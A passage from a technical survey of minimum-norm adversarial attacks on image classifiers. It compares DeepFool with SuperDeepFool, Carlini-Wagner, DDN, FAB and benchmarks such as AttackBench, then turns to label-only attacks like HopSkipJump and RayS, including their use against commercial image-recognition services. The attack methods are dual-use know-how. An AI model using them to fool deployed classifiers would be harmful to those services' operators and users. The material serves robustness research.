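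Such bends may matter in real networks too. Paiton and colleagues found that the boundary near a CIFAR-10 image bends around the image in some directions and away from it in others. In normally trained networks, it bends away on average.

### How much shorter the perturbations become

SuperDeepFool's perturbations are better aligned with the normal than DeepFool's. The cosine at the returned endpoint rose from 0.89 to 0.92 on LeNet, from 0.14 to 0.72 on ResNet-18 and from 0.21 to 0.80 on the WideResNet. A cosine of 0.72 still corresponds to an angle of 44 degrees, so many of SuperDeepFool's perturbations are probably not minimal either.

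The perturbations are also much shorter. The table gives the median ℓ2 size, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and the average number of gradient computations per image in brackets:

| Network | DeepFool | SuperDeepFool |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.26 (14) | 0.09 (25) |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 0.29 (19) | 0.10 (32) |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.31 (23) | 0.09 (37) |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training, ImageNet | 1.36 (34) | 0.80 (49) |
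| Network trained for provable robustness, MNIST | 5.31 (43) | 1.37 (52) |

On the normally trained ImageNet network, DeepFool's median perturbation is more than three times as large as SuperDeepFool's. The true median distance to the boundary can't be larger than SuperDeepFool's median, so DeepFool overstates it by at least that factor. On the MNIST network, DeepFool failed to change the label of 6.6% of the images. SuperDeepFool changed the label of every image, but a slower attack reached a lower median of 1.26, so SuperDeepFool also missed the minimum on many images.

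DeepFool's error comes partly from stepping too far and partly from taking the wrong direction. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues ran DeepFool and SuperDeepFool with and without a final search that shrinks the perturbation to the boundary, which makes it possible to separate the two. On a normally trained WideResNet, shrinking reduced DeepFool's perturbations from 0.19 to 0.16, while SuperDeepFool's measured 0.09 after shrinking. (The 0.26 in the table comes from a separate test of the same architecture.) Stepping too far therefore explains about 30% of the gap between the attacks, and direction explains the rest. On three adversarially trained networks, stepping too far explained between 40% and 72% of the gap. Those networks also differed in other ways, so the spread can't be attributed to the training alone.

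SuperDeepFool can also speed up tests that fix the maximum size of the perturbation. AutoAttack, a widely used test of this kind, runs four attacks in sequence and counts the images that are still classified correctly. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues replaced the attack that needs the most computation with SuperDeepFool and tested the new sequence on six adversarially trained networks. It used 23% to 65% fewer gradient computations than the original, and found more errors on four networks, the same number on one and fewer on one.

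### Conclusions that depended on DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' warning about imprecise attacks also applies to DeepFool, as an experiment in *SuperDeepFool* shows. The experiment compared ResNet-18 networks with and without max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small region of the image. Max-pooling raised the median boundary distance from 0.40 to 0.90 when measured with DeepFool, but only from 0.16 to 0.21 when measured with SuperDeepFool. A researcher who used only DeepFool would have concluded that max-pooling more than doubled robustness, when the better estimate is a gain of about 30%.

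In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Mickisch, Assion and colleagues used DeepFool to track boundary distances during training. They explicitly assumed that the distance equals the length of DeepFool's perturbation. When DeepFool failed on an image, they added random noise and tried again until it succeeded. The measured distances jumped after the first pass through the training data and then fell, so they concluded that the boundary moves closer to images as training continues. With adversarial training, the distances stayed higher.

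The true distance probably did fall along with DeepFool's lengths, though the size of the fall is uncertain. The lengths could also have fallen because DeepFool's excess over the true distance shrank, but that seems unlikely here. Training probably makes a network less linear, which would tend to increase the excess and push the measured distances up. Some of the networks were also small, and DeepFool did much better on LeNet than on the larger networks. Mickisch and colleagues called for a check of DeepFool's estimates, using stronger attacks or formal verification methods that give a lower limit on the distance.

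Their finding about adversarial training may be an understatement. On the ImageNet ResNet-50 networks in the table, adversarial training makes DeepFool's median perturbation 4.4 times as large and SuperDeepFool's nearly nine times as large. DeepFool's relative error is greater on the normally trained network, so DeepFool makes the two networks look more alike than they are.

Assuming that DeepFool returns the nearest boundary point can cause larger errors when a study uses the endpoint's location as well as its distance. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) looked for ways to detect gradient masking with little computation. In gradient masking, a network's gradients become useless for finding adversarial examples, although such examples still exist. One of the proposed measures relied on the assumption about DeepFool. It compared the gradient of the logit gap at the original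 image with the gradient at DeepFool's endpoint. A high cosine similarity was meant to indicate that the gradient at the image already pointed along the shortest path to the boundary.

This measure performed worst of those Gomes tried. One network, trained on fast gradient sign examples, clearly masked its gradients, since it classified 77% of test images correctly under a single-step attack but none under a stronger attack of the same size. It scored 0.79, while a strong published defence with no signs of masking scored only 0.53. Gomes suggested that the measure's reliance on DeepFool might be the cause. Another possible reason is that robust networks have more distant boundaries, so the measure compares gradients at points farther apart.

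The measure is also circular. DeepFool finds its endpoint by following gradients, starting with the one at the image, and the measure then compares that first gradient with the gradient at the endpoint. In the parabola example starting from (0, 0.1), the cosine between the gradient at the input and the gradient at DeepFool's endpoint is 0.95, but its cosine with the gradient at the true nearest point is 0.71. The measure would therefore make the first gradient look much more reliable than it is.

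*INSIGHT* (2025), which presents a system for reasoning about artefacts in AI-generated images, still says that DeepFool "finds minimal perturbations required for misclassification". It reports that the system ranked artefacts consistently under this attack. This is evidence that the ranking is stable against the perturbations DeepFool found, but a smaller perturbation in another direction could change it.

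### DeepFool as an upper bound

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues don't claim that DeepFool finds the exact minimum, but its result is still useful. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, treat the result of every minimum-norm attack as an upper bound on the true distance. A short DeepFool perturbation therefore proves that the image is fragile, but the image may still be fragile if the perturbation is long. If DeepFool fails to change the label, it provides no bound.

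Upper bounds from different attacks can be combined by keeping the smallest one for each image, so adding DeepFool to a set of attacks can't make the estimate worse. Scionis and colleagues combine seven attacks in this way. The seven don't include DeepFool or SuperDeepFool, but one begins with a first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary, the same idea behind DeepFool's first step.

DeepFool's speed is a weaker reason to use it than it was in 2015. On the CIFAR-10 WideResNet, SuperDeepFool reduced the median perturbation by about two thirds with only 11 more gradient computations per image. DeepFool is still a reasonable choice for a quick upper bound on the distance to the boundary or as a starting point for another search, but a study that treats an attack's endpoint as the nearest boundary point needs a more accurate attack.

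## Other gradient-based searches and how they compare

DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, even if most of its computing budget is left. Later minimum-norm attacks use the remaining budget to shrink the perturbation after the label first changes. These later attacks differ mainly in how they balance changing the label against keeping the perturbation small.

### A penalty with a searched weight

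Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, replaced the requirement that the label change with a penalty. For a target class t, their ℓ2 attack uses gradient descent to solve

minimise ‖r‖² + c · max(gap(x + r), 0)

Here, gap is the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of t, so the penalty becomes zero once t has the highest logit. For untargeted attacks, they run the search with each wrong class as t.

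The result depends on the weight c. In the earlier linear example, with a score gap of 10 and a gradient of length 5, c = 0.4 gives a change of length 1, which is halfway to the boundary. With c = 0.8 the change has length 2 and exactly reaches the boundary. Larger weights give the same solution here, but in a real network they make the first steps greedy, because closing the gap then matters far more than keeping the change small. Carlini and Wagner therefore use a binary search to find the smallest c that changes the label. In their tests, this choice came within 5% of the result for the best c on 70% of images, and within 30% on 98%.

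The penalty also corrects DeepFool's error in the parabola example, where the perturbation from (0, 0.1) was 24% too long. Gradient descent with the smallest weight that works, about 0.87, ends at the true nearest point, (0.43, 0.75). From (0, 0), though, the gradient has no sideways component, so descent goes straight to (1, 0), as DeepFool does. Carlini and Wagner guard against this by restarting from random points near the image. Here, starting slightly off the axis is enough to reach one of the two nearest points.

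Carlini and Wagner compared seven penalty functions and found that the choice changed the average perturbation size by up to a factor of three. The logit gap worked best. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, did badly because its gradient was about a millionth at the original image and about a half at the closest adversarial example. A penalty weight large enough to start the search was therefore far too large near the boundary.

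An ℓ∞ penalty acts only on the pixel with the largest change, so gradient descent can oscillate between two pixels. Carlini and Wagner avoid this by penalising every change above a threshold, which they lower by 10% at a time. For ℓ0, they run their ℓ2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing the pixel that contributes least, until the attack fails.

Their ℓ2 attack found much smaller perturbations than DeepFool. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, later compared the same two attacks on networks of the same designs, using the DeepFool code in Foolbox, a software library of attacks. The table gives average ℓ2 sizes:

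| Network | Study | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | Carlini and Wagner | 1.36 | 2.11 |
| | Rony and colleagues | 1.40 | 1.97 |
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | Carlini and Wagner | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| | Rony and colleagues | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | Carlini and Wagner | 0.32 | 0.91 |
| | Rony and colleagues | 0.47 | 0.38 |

On CIFAR-10, DeepFool's perturbations were five times as long as Carlini-Wagner's in one study and only 16% longer in the other. The two groups trained their own copies of the network, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference. Carlini and Wagner wrote their own version of DeepFool. They reported that it failed on networks trained by defensive distillation, a defence that makes logits about 100 times larger, because the gradients of the probabilities vanished. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves DeepFool's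 steps unchanged, since the gap and its gradient grow by the same factor, so their version may have used probabilities instead of logits.

### Growing and shrinking a radius

Searching for c is slow, and the best value varies widely. On MNIST, Rony and colleagues found values from 1/2,048 to 32. Their attack, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), has no penalty. It keeps the perturbation r at a chosen length ε and repeats two operations:

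1. Add a step of length α in the direction g that increases the loss fastest: d = r + αg/‖g‖.
2. Rescale the result to the new length: r = εd/‖d‖. The length ε grows by 5% if the previous image still had its original label and shrinks by 5% if it didn't.

The direction of the perturbation r can keep improving after the label has changed. When the boundary is tangent to the sphere of radius ε around the image, the gradient is parallel to r, so the direction stops changing. The length of r then oscillates, moving the perturbed image back and forth across the boundary, and the attack returns the shortest perturbation that changed the label.

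In the parabola example, DDN starting from (0, 0.1) moves around the circle towards the true nearest point. From (0, 0), it ends at (1, 0), as DeepFool does. DDN therefore corrects DeepFool's early stop but can still end on the wrong part of the boundary.

DDN was much faster than Carlini-Wagner. On MNIST, 100 iterations of DDN came within 5% of the perturbation size that Carlini-Wagner reached with about 54,000 gradient computations. On 1,000 ImageNet images, DDN took less than 10 minutes, while Carlini-Wagner took more than 35 hours.

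Whether DeepFool or DDN found smaller perturbations depended on the network. On Inception v3, DeepFool had the smallest median perturbation, 0.27 compared with 0.32 for DDN, although DDN also had to round its images to valid 8-bit values. On a normally trained WideResNet for CIFAR-10, the median was 0.42 for DeepFool, 0.14 for DDN and 0.13 for Carlini-Wagner. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, it was 5.29 for DeepFool, 1.90 for DDN and 2.11 for Carlini-Wagner. Taking the smallest result across attacks for each MNIST image lowered the median to 1.83, so DDN had missed smaller perturbations on some images.

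The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN) extends the idea to the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. *HO-FMN* (2024) describes FMN as starting with no limit on the perturbation's size, lowering the limit while the image is misclassified, and updating the perturbation within that limit. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021), which introduced FMN, reports that it found smaller perturbations than competing attacks in ℓ0 and ℓ1 and matched them in ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

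### Linear steps that keep the original image in view

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, stayed closer to DeepFool. Their attack, FAB, also computes a linearised boundary at the current point xᵢ, but projects both xᵢ and the original image x onto it. The next point is a weighted average:

xᵢ₊₁ = (1 − a) · projection of xᵢ + a · projection of x

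The weight a is the distance from xᵢ to the linearised boundary, divided by the sum of that distance and the distance from x to the same boundary. When xᵢ is near the boundary, a is small, so the attack relies mostly on the projection of xᵢ, where the linear approximation is most accurate. Croce and Hein also cap a at 0.1, or 0.05 for large photographs. SuperDeepFool makes a similar correction towards the original image, but at full strength and only after DeepFool has crossed the boundary.

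After each crossing, FAB records the perturbation, shrinks it by 10% and continues from there. In the parabola example from (0, 0.1), leaving out a small deliberate overshoot, the perturbations at the first four crossings have lengths 0.97, 0.93, 0.91 and 0.90. DeepFool would have stopped at the first crossing, while further iterations of FAB bring the length close to the true minimum of 0.78. FAB can also restart from random points, and it ends with a short search along the line back to the original image.

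Croce and Hein added these changes to DeepFool in stages on an adversarially trained MNIST network. The pull towards the original image helped even without the repeated crossings, and random restarts helped further. Across 30 combinations of network and perturbation size on MNIST and CIFAR-10, average robust accuracy in ℓ2, which is lower for stronger attacks, was 56% under DeepFool, 45% under Carlini-Wagner and 36% under FAB with 100 restarts. Ten restarts were almost as good as 100. But on a simplified version of ImageNet, a fixed-budget attack did slightly better than FAB in ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

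*An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2019) describes MarginAttack, which alternates between restoration and projection. Restoration moves the point towards the boundary by a DeepFool step, which may be shortened. In ℓ2, projection then moves the point towards the original image at right angles to the gradient, which shortens the perturbation while keeping the logit gap roughly constant.

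Zhang and colleagues prove that MarginAttack converges to a particular boundary point, whereas the convergence results for DeepFool only show that it reaches the boundary somewhere. The MarginAttack theorem allows the kinks that ReLU creates, but it has nine assumptions, including that the search has already entered a neighbourhood with a single closest point to the input, and that the boundary there does not curve too tightly around the input. That point could still be only a local minimum, like (0.58, −0.65) in the parabola example, so the theorem does not guarantee that the search finds the closest point on the whole boundary.

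The Brendel-Bethge attack starts from an input that the model already mislabels, which can be far from the original, and follows the decision boundary towards the original to shorten the distance. According to *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019), which introduced the attack, gradients near the boundary are fairly reliable, while methods such as Carlini-Wagner can get stuck in regions far from it. The attack needs a mislabelled starting point, and the choice of that point may affect which part of the boundary it follows.

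### Adjusting the weight during the search

Primal-dual attacks keep the penalty but avoid a separate search for its weight. They treat the weight λ as a second unknown in

‖r‖ + λ · gap(x + r)

Each iteration changes r to lower this sum, then raises λ if the label hasn't changed and lowers it if it has. The attacks PDGD and PDPGD work this way. PDPGD handles the norm in a separate "proximal" step, which in ℓ1 shrinks every pixel's change by the same amount and sets the smallest changes to zero. ALMA, an augmented-Lagrangian attack, also updates the weight, but adds a term that penalises large violations more heavily. All three can keep shortening a perturbation after the label changes.

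In ℓ0, the number of changed pixels gives gradient descent nothing to follow, because a slightly smaller change to a pixel still counts as one. The attack σ-zero replaces the count with the smooth sum

Σⱼ rⱼ² / (rⱼ² + σ)

With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.3 counts as 0.99 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. Gradient descent can therefore push small changes towards zero, and the attack also removes changes below an adaptive threshold.

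### AttackBench

Papers that introduce attacks usually compare them under conditions their authors chose, as the two sets of DeepFool results above illustrate. Cinà and colleagues built the AttackBench benchmark to compare attacks under equal conditions. They tested 102 implementations of about 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks, and a smaller selection on four ImageNet networks. Each implementation could make at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. The benchmark saved the best perturbation each attack found, even if the attack returned a worse one.

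The score uses robustness curves, which plot robust accuracy against perturbation size. A better attack gives a lower curve. For each image, Cinà and colleagues took the smallest perturbation that any implementation had found, and they treated these results together as a single best attack. Let ε₀ be the size at which that attack's curve reaches zero, and let B be the network's accuracy on unaltered images times ε₀. Then

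score = (B − area under the attack's curve) / (B − area under the best attack's curve)

with both areas measured from 0 to ε₀. A score of 100% means the attack matched the best known perturbation on essentially every image. An attack that never succeeds within ε₀ scores zero.

The table gives average scores on the CIFAR-10 networks, with DeepFool's from its Foolbox implementation:

| Norm | Two highest-scoring attacks | DeepFool |
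|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero 98.4, FMN 85.3 | – |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD 93.2, APGD 90.9 | – |
| ℓ2 | DDN 92.9, APGD 92.9 | 40.6 |
| ℓ∞ | targeted APGD 97.6, APGD 97.5 | 46.8 |

APGD (Auto-PGD) is a fixed-budget attack that takes repeated gradient steps within a size limit and adjusts the step length automatically. Its targeted version tries several wrong classes and keeps the best result. To find minimal perturbations with such attacks, Cinà and colleagues ran them at up to ten limits. They doubled the limit after a failure or halved it after a success until they had bracketed the smallest limit that worked, then narrowed the bracket by binary search. Although the runs shared the budget of 2,000 passes, APGD tied with DDN in ℓ2 and beat every dedicated minimum-norm attack in ℓ∞. An attack can therefore find small perturbations without minimising their size directly.

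Most of the top-scoring attacks use only the gradient's direction or signs, and none of the first-place attacks uses a fixed step size.

DeepFool was much faster than DDN. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, it took 21 seconds and 161 passes per image, while DDN took 262 seconds and all 2,000 passes. DeepFool scored 67.2 on that network and DDN scored 98.0. The two attacks therefore used different amounts of computation despite having the same budget, but DeepFool can't use the passes it has left.

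### Where DeepFool loses

The average of 40.6 hides large differences between networks. These are the individual ℓ2 scores:

| CIFAR-10 network | DeepFool | FAB | ALMA | DDN | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 67.2 | 96.9 | 98.9 | 98.0 | 97.9 |
| Trained for provable robustness | 57.6 | 86.1 | 82.8 | 88.7 | 81.1 |
| Adversarially trained to generalise to unseen attacks | 27.1 | 97.4 | 62.5 | 97.9 | 96.6 |
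| Adversarially trained with extra data augmentation | 50.0 | 95.6 | 98.4 | 96.6 | 96.0 |
| Defended by obscuring gradients | 0.9 | 1.2 | 37.6 | 83.2 | 92.8 |

Without the last network, DeepFool's average would be about 50, so that network explains only part of its low rank. DeepFool trails DDN by more than 30 points on every network.

FAB does well on the first four networks but fails almost as badly as DeepFool on the last. Both attacks jump to where a linear approximation places the boundary, and that location can be far off if the gradient changes abruptly over short distances. DDN and APGD need only a useful direction from the gradient, because they set each step's length separately. On the last network, DeepFool changed the label of every image and FAB changed 98% of them, so their success rates don't show that the perturbations were far too large.

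Croce and Hein presented FAB as resistant to gradient masking, and one of their experiments supports this for masking caused by large logits. On one CIFAR-10 network, the logits were so large that the loss gradient vanished, and a standard fixed-budget attack left 90% of images correctly classified. After they divided the logits by a million and increased the step size, the same attack left 2.5%. FAB left 0.3% without any adjustment because, like DeepFool, it is unaffected by the scale of the logits. AttackBench shows that this protection doesn't extend to erratic gradients.

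### How much the ranking depends on the yardstick

AttackBench compares attacks with the smallest perturbation that any of them found, so its scores can't show whether they all missed a nearer part of the boundary. This reference also depends on how many attacks contribute to it. In ℓ2 it combines 42 implementations on CIFAR-10 but only nine on ImageNet, where the best scores are higher. The weaker reference may explain some of that difference, although Cinà and colleagues left out only implementations that had done poorly on CIFAR-10.

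The score also isn't a ratio of distances, so a score of 93 doesn't mean that an attack's perturbations are within 7% of the shortest known length. If a network classifies every image correctly, the area under a robustness curve equals the average perturbation size, with sizes above ε₀ counted as ε₀. Suppose the best known perturbation has size 0.1 for nearly all images and 1 for a single image, so that ε₀ = 1. An attack that returns perturbations of size 0.2 on nearly all images scores about (1 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.1) = 89%, although its perturbations are typically twice as long as the best known ones.

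Different implementations of the same attack can get very different scores. In ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9 in its original code and about 26 in the ART library, whose version used up the budget on restarts. On ImageNet in ℓ2, the original APGD scored 36.2 and a reimplementation with a different loss function scored 95.9. FMN's average in ℓ2 on CIFAR-10 was about 91 in one library and 54 in Foolbox. DeepFool's low score is less likely to be due to its implementation, because its original code averaged 40.7, almost the same as the Foolbox version, and ART's version averaged 32.3.

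The Brendel-Bethge result is weak evidence about the method. The perturbations from Foolbox's version averaged 30.9 in ℓ2, but on the undefended network it changed the label of only 5.4% of images and made about 630 forward passes and no backward passes per image. It apparently never found a starting point for most images, so its gradient search didn't begin.

Some low scores don't fit the score's definition. On the undefended network, the TorchAttacks library's version of APGD made one forward pass, computed no gradients and succeeded on 5.2% of images, probably ones the network already got wrong. The formula should give it a score near zero, yet AttackBench lists 66.2, almost the same as DeepFool's 67.2. This makes the order at the bottom of the ranking unreliable. The problem matters less for the comparison between DeepFool and DDN, since Foolbox's versions of both changed the predicted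 label of nearly every image, and Rony and colleagues had already found large gaps between the two on some networks.

AttackBench records distances, so it can't show whether two high-scoring attacks agree on the direction. The attacks could reach different parts of the boundary that are about equally far from the input.

### Combining attacks

No attack in AttackBench scored 100%, so each missed the best known perturbation on some images. Scionis and colleagues therefore built combinations of attacks that complement one another. Starting with no attacks, they repeatedly gave more passes to whichever attack improved the combined score most per extra pass. They chose the combinations using 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others. The scores on the two groups differed by less than half a percentage point.

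APGD-min turns APGD into a true minimum-norm attack. It keeps APGD's gradient steps but, like FMN, shrinks the limit on perturbation size after a success and expands it after a failure, so a single run replaces the series of runs at different limits.

For ℓ2, the largest combination divides 12,000 passes among ALMA, PDGD and APGD-min. DDN was available but received none, even though it had tied for first place in AttackBench. An attack adds nothing to a combination if the others already find equally short perturbations on the same images. ALMA's failures on some networks matter less in a combination, because another attack can supply the result where ALMA fails.

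With 12,000 passes, the combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 test networks in ℓ1, on 12 in ℓ2 and on 10 in ℓ∞. The comparison somewhat favours the combinations. To get a curve for AutoAttack, Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten perturbation sizes and drew straight lines between the results, which makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is wherever the true curve lies below those lines. They also built the reference curve from the same pool of attacks as the combinations, which did not include AutoAttack, so AutoAttack gets no credit for any shorter perturbations that only it can find.

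## Searching over directions with labels alone

The attacks in the previous section need gradients, but someone attacking a commercial image-recognition service often gets back only a label for each image submitted, and each query takes time or costs money. Label-only attacks therefore search over directions for the v with the smallest directional distance g(v). According to *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, measuring g(v) once, by binary search along the ray, usually takes about 20 queries.

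A search that improves its direction step by step can still miss the weakest one. Suppose a flat boundary lies 6 units to the right of an input, and another class fills a disc of radius 1 centred 5 units to the left. The shortest distance to a label change is 4 units, straight to the left. The distance rises as the ray turns away from that direction, reaching 4.9 at about 11.5 degrees, where the ray grazes the disc. It then jumps to infinity, because a leftward ray that misses the disc never meets another class. For rightward rays, the distance is 6 divided by the cosine of the angle from straight right, so it falls smoothly to 6 as the angle shrinks to zero. A search that starts with a rightward direction and makes small improvements therefore ends at 6 without detecting the disc.

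Practical methods need some way to narrow the search, because random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular to the boundary normal. For a CIFAR-10 image, a random direction has roughly a 1 in 70 million chance of having a cosine of 0.1 or more with the normal. Even at a cosine of 0.1, a flat boundary is ten times as far away as it is along the normal.

### Walking along the boundary

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced Boundary Attack, which starts from a random noise image that the network already mislabels. Each step makes a random sideways move at a constant distance from the original image, then a small move towards the original. The attack keeps the new image only if its label is still wrong. Near a flat boundary, about half of the sideways moves should leave the image mislabelled, so the attack makes these moves smaller when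 far fewer do. It has converged when the moves towards the original shrink to zero.

Brendel and colleagues compared the final distances with those of three gradient-based attacks: the fast gradient sign method, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. The fast gradient sign perturbations were roughly two to four times as long as DeepFool's. For the other attacks, the table gives median ℓ2 lengths as multiples of DeepFool's, calculated from the reported squared distances:

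| Network | Carlini-Wagner | Boundary Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 1.14 | 0.98 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.73 | 1.24 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1.71 | 1.15 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 1.21 | 1.12 |

Boundary Attack found perturbations nearly as small as DeepFool's, or smaller, on every network, but it needed far more computation. On ResNet-50 it made 1.2 million predictions per image, while DeepFool made about 7 predictions and 37 gradient computations. Matching DeepFool is weak evidence of reaching the minimum, since SuperDeepFool's median perturbation on another ResNet-50 was less than a third of DeepFool's.

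When Brendel and colleagues ran the attack ten times on one image, the runs ended at two different perturbations of similar length. The classifier may be almost equally weak in both directions, but a single run would have found only one.

Label-only attacks have an advantage when a defence hides gradients. On networks trained with defensive distillation, the fast gradient sign method failed completely, but Boundary Attack still worked. Its perturbations were 8% longer than on the ordinary network for MNIST and 52% longer for CIFAR-10.

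Boundary Attack discards every move that restores the original label, although those failures also carry information about where the boundary lies. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use them to estimate the boundary normal. Each iteration of their attack has three steps:

1. Search along the line between the current mislabelled image and the original until the image is almost on the boundary.
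2. Add many small random steps to this image and query the label after each one. Average the steps, counting those that give a wrong label as positive and the rest as negative. The sideways parts mostly cancel, leaving an estimate of the normal.
3. Move along the estimated normal, further into the wrong class, and halve the move until the label is wrong. Then return to step 1.

The third step moves the point farther from the original but improves its direction. Suppose a flat boundary is 1 unit from the original, and the attack starts at a boundary point 2 units away, 60 degrees off the normal. If the estimate of the normal is exact, the first outward move has length 2. The line back to the original then crosses the boundary 30 degrees off the normal, at a distance of 1.15. After another iteration, the angle is 18 degrees and the distance is 1.05.

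Chen and colleagues proved that the angle shrinks to zero for a smooth two-class problem, provided the attack has exact gradients instead of estimates. This guarantees the alignment condition from the section on testing perturbations, but points other than the nearest one, such as (1, 0) in the parabola example, can also meet it. They also warn that a targeted attack, which starts from an arbitrary image of the target class, may get trapped in a bad local minimum.

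The distances depend heavily on the number of queries. This table gives median ℓ2 distances for untargeted attacks, with Opt standing for the attack of Cheng and colleagues that introduced g:

| Network | Queries | Boundary Attack | Opt | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 2.78 | 2.07 | 0.56 |
| | 5,000 | 2.34 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| | 20,000 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1,000 | 36.86 | 33.60 | 9.75 |
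| | 5,000 | 31.95 | 13.91 | 2.30 |
| | 20,000 | 2.71 | 5.26 | 0.84 |

On ImageNet, HopSkipJump's median perturbation is nearly 12 times as large after 1,000 queries as after 20,000, and the attack had still not converged after 25,000. A large perturbation from a label-only attack may therefore be due more to a small number of queries than to the network's robustness.

For targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues report an average distance of 0.33 for Carlini-Wagner. HopSkipJump's median on the ResNet was 0.41 after 5,000 queries and 0.21 after 20,000. On ImageNet, Carlini-Wagner averaged 0.96, while HopSkipJump's median was still 10.95 after 20,000 queries. Comparing averages with medians is imprecise, but that can hardly explain the ImageNet gap.

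Attacks that use only labels sometimes succeed more often than attacks that use gradients. On an adversarially trained MNIST network with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, HopSkipJump succeeded on 11.0% of images with 50,000 queries, while an attack that repeats small fast gradient sign steps succeeded on 7.4%.

### Assuming a nearly flat boundary

*GeoDA* (2020) relies on the observation that decision boundaries curve little near images, so it can estimate normals with fewer queries. On a perfectly flat boundary, the normal is the same everywhere and g has a single minimum, so small improvements in direction lead to the best one. *GeoDA* reports a proof that its ℓ2 attack converges to the minimal perturbation, but such a guarantee can't hold for boundaries of every shape. In the disc example, an attack that fits a flat surface to the boundary on the right would settle at 6 and miss the disc.

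SurFree also treats the boundary as flat but doesn't use normals, according to *CGBA* (2023), which describes a later attack of the same kind. *CGBA* also says that GeoDA becomes less effective when the boundary is sufficiently curved. The CGBA attack searches for the boundary along a semicircular path guided by the estimated normal, and a variant handles stronger curvature. This helps when the boundary bends near the current point, but it doesn't reveal a separate region of another class elsewhere.

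### Searching only among sign vectors

RayS restricts every coordinate of the direction to +1 or −1, so all pixel values change by the same amount. This suits ℓ∞ because, when the score gap is linear, the smallest change that reaches the boundary has this form. RayS starts with +1 everywhere and measures the distance to the boundary. It then tries flipping the signs in each half of the image in turn, then in each quarter, each eighth and so on, and keeps a flip only if it shortens the distance.

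For a linear gap, a complete pass over single pixel values would find the best sign vector, because each sign can be corrected independently of the others. That pass takes at least one query per value, or about 150,000 for an ImageNet image. Testing larger blocks takes fewer queries, but flipping a block can correct some signs and spoil others, with little net effect. In a nonlinear network, the effect of one flip also depends on the other signs, so the search can stop at a direction that no single flip improves.

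*ADBA* (2024) saves queries by comparing pairs of directions without measuring each distance precisely. If only one direction changes the label at the current radius, the attack keeps that one. If both do, it reduces the radius until one no longer does. A variant chooses the comparison radius from the median of the distribution of boundary distances.

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack* introduces DPAttack, which also improves the starting direction. DPAttack divides the image into small blocks and measures how much each spatial frequency varies from block to block. It then generates random noise with the same variation and uses the signs of that noise as the starting direction, without querying the classifier. On ResNet-50, this direction reached the boundary at an average ℓ∞ distance of 0.078, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 for random noise, random images and the starting directions used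 by RayS and ADBA.

The idea behind this starting point is that networks are most sensitive to the frequencies that vary most in the image, but the evidence is mixed. For brightness, the correlation between sensitivity and variation was 0.81 for a vision transformer and 0.03 for ResNet-50, although brightness matters much more than colour in both networks.

The paper also offers a proof that the starting direction shortens the expected distance to a flat boundary. It shows that, under a statistical model of the image and the gradient, this direction agrees with the gradient's signs more often than chance, then applies the cosine rule to conclude that the expected distance must be smaller. This last step doesn't follow, because a few badly aligned starts can dominate an average distance. If R is the shortest distance to the boundary, a method whose cosine is always 0.1 has an average distance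 of 10R. A method whose cosine is 0.3 half the time and 0.01 otherwise has a higher average cosine, 0.155, but an average distance of about 52R. The measured starting distances support the method better than the proof does.

After choosing a start, DPAttack flips whole runs of equal signs instead of fixed blocks, which reduces the 150,000 values of an ImageNet image to between about 6,000 and 20,000 units. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet images on which each attack fooled ResNet-50 without changing any pixel value by more than 0.05:

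| Queries | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.5 | 22.5 | 55.0 |
| 500 | 70.5 | 87.5 | 92.0 |
| 1,000 | 89.5 | 93.5 | 97.5 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

DPAttack's advantage is therefore mostly speed. The attack stops once the perturbation is within the limit, so these results can't show whether it would have found the smallest possible perturbation. On an adversarially trained ImageNet network, its lead over ADBA after 1,000 queries was also small (48.5% to 45.0%).

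### Finding a direction that works at all

In a targeted attack, most sign vectors may never lead to the target class, so g is infinite along them and RayS has no distance to improve. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates finding a direction that reaches the target class from shortening the distance along it.

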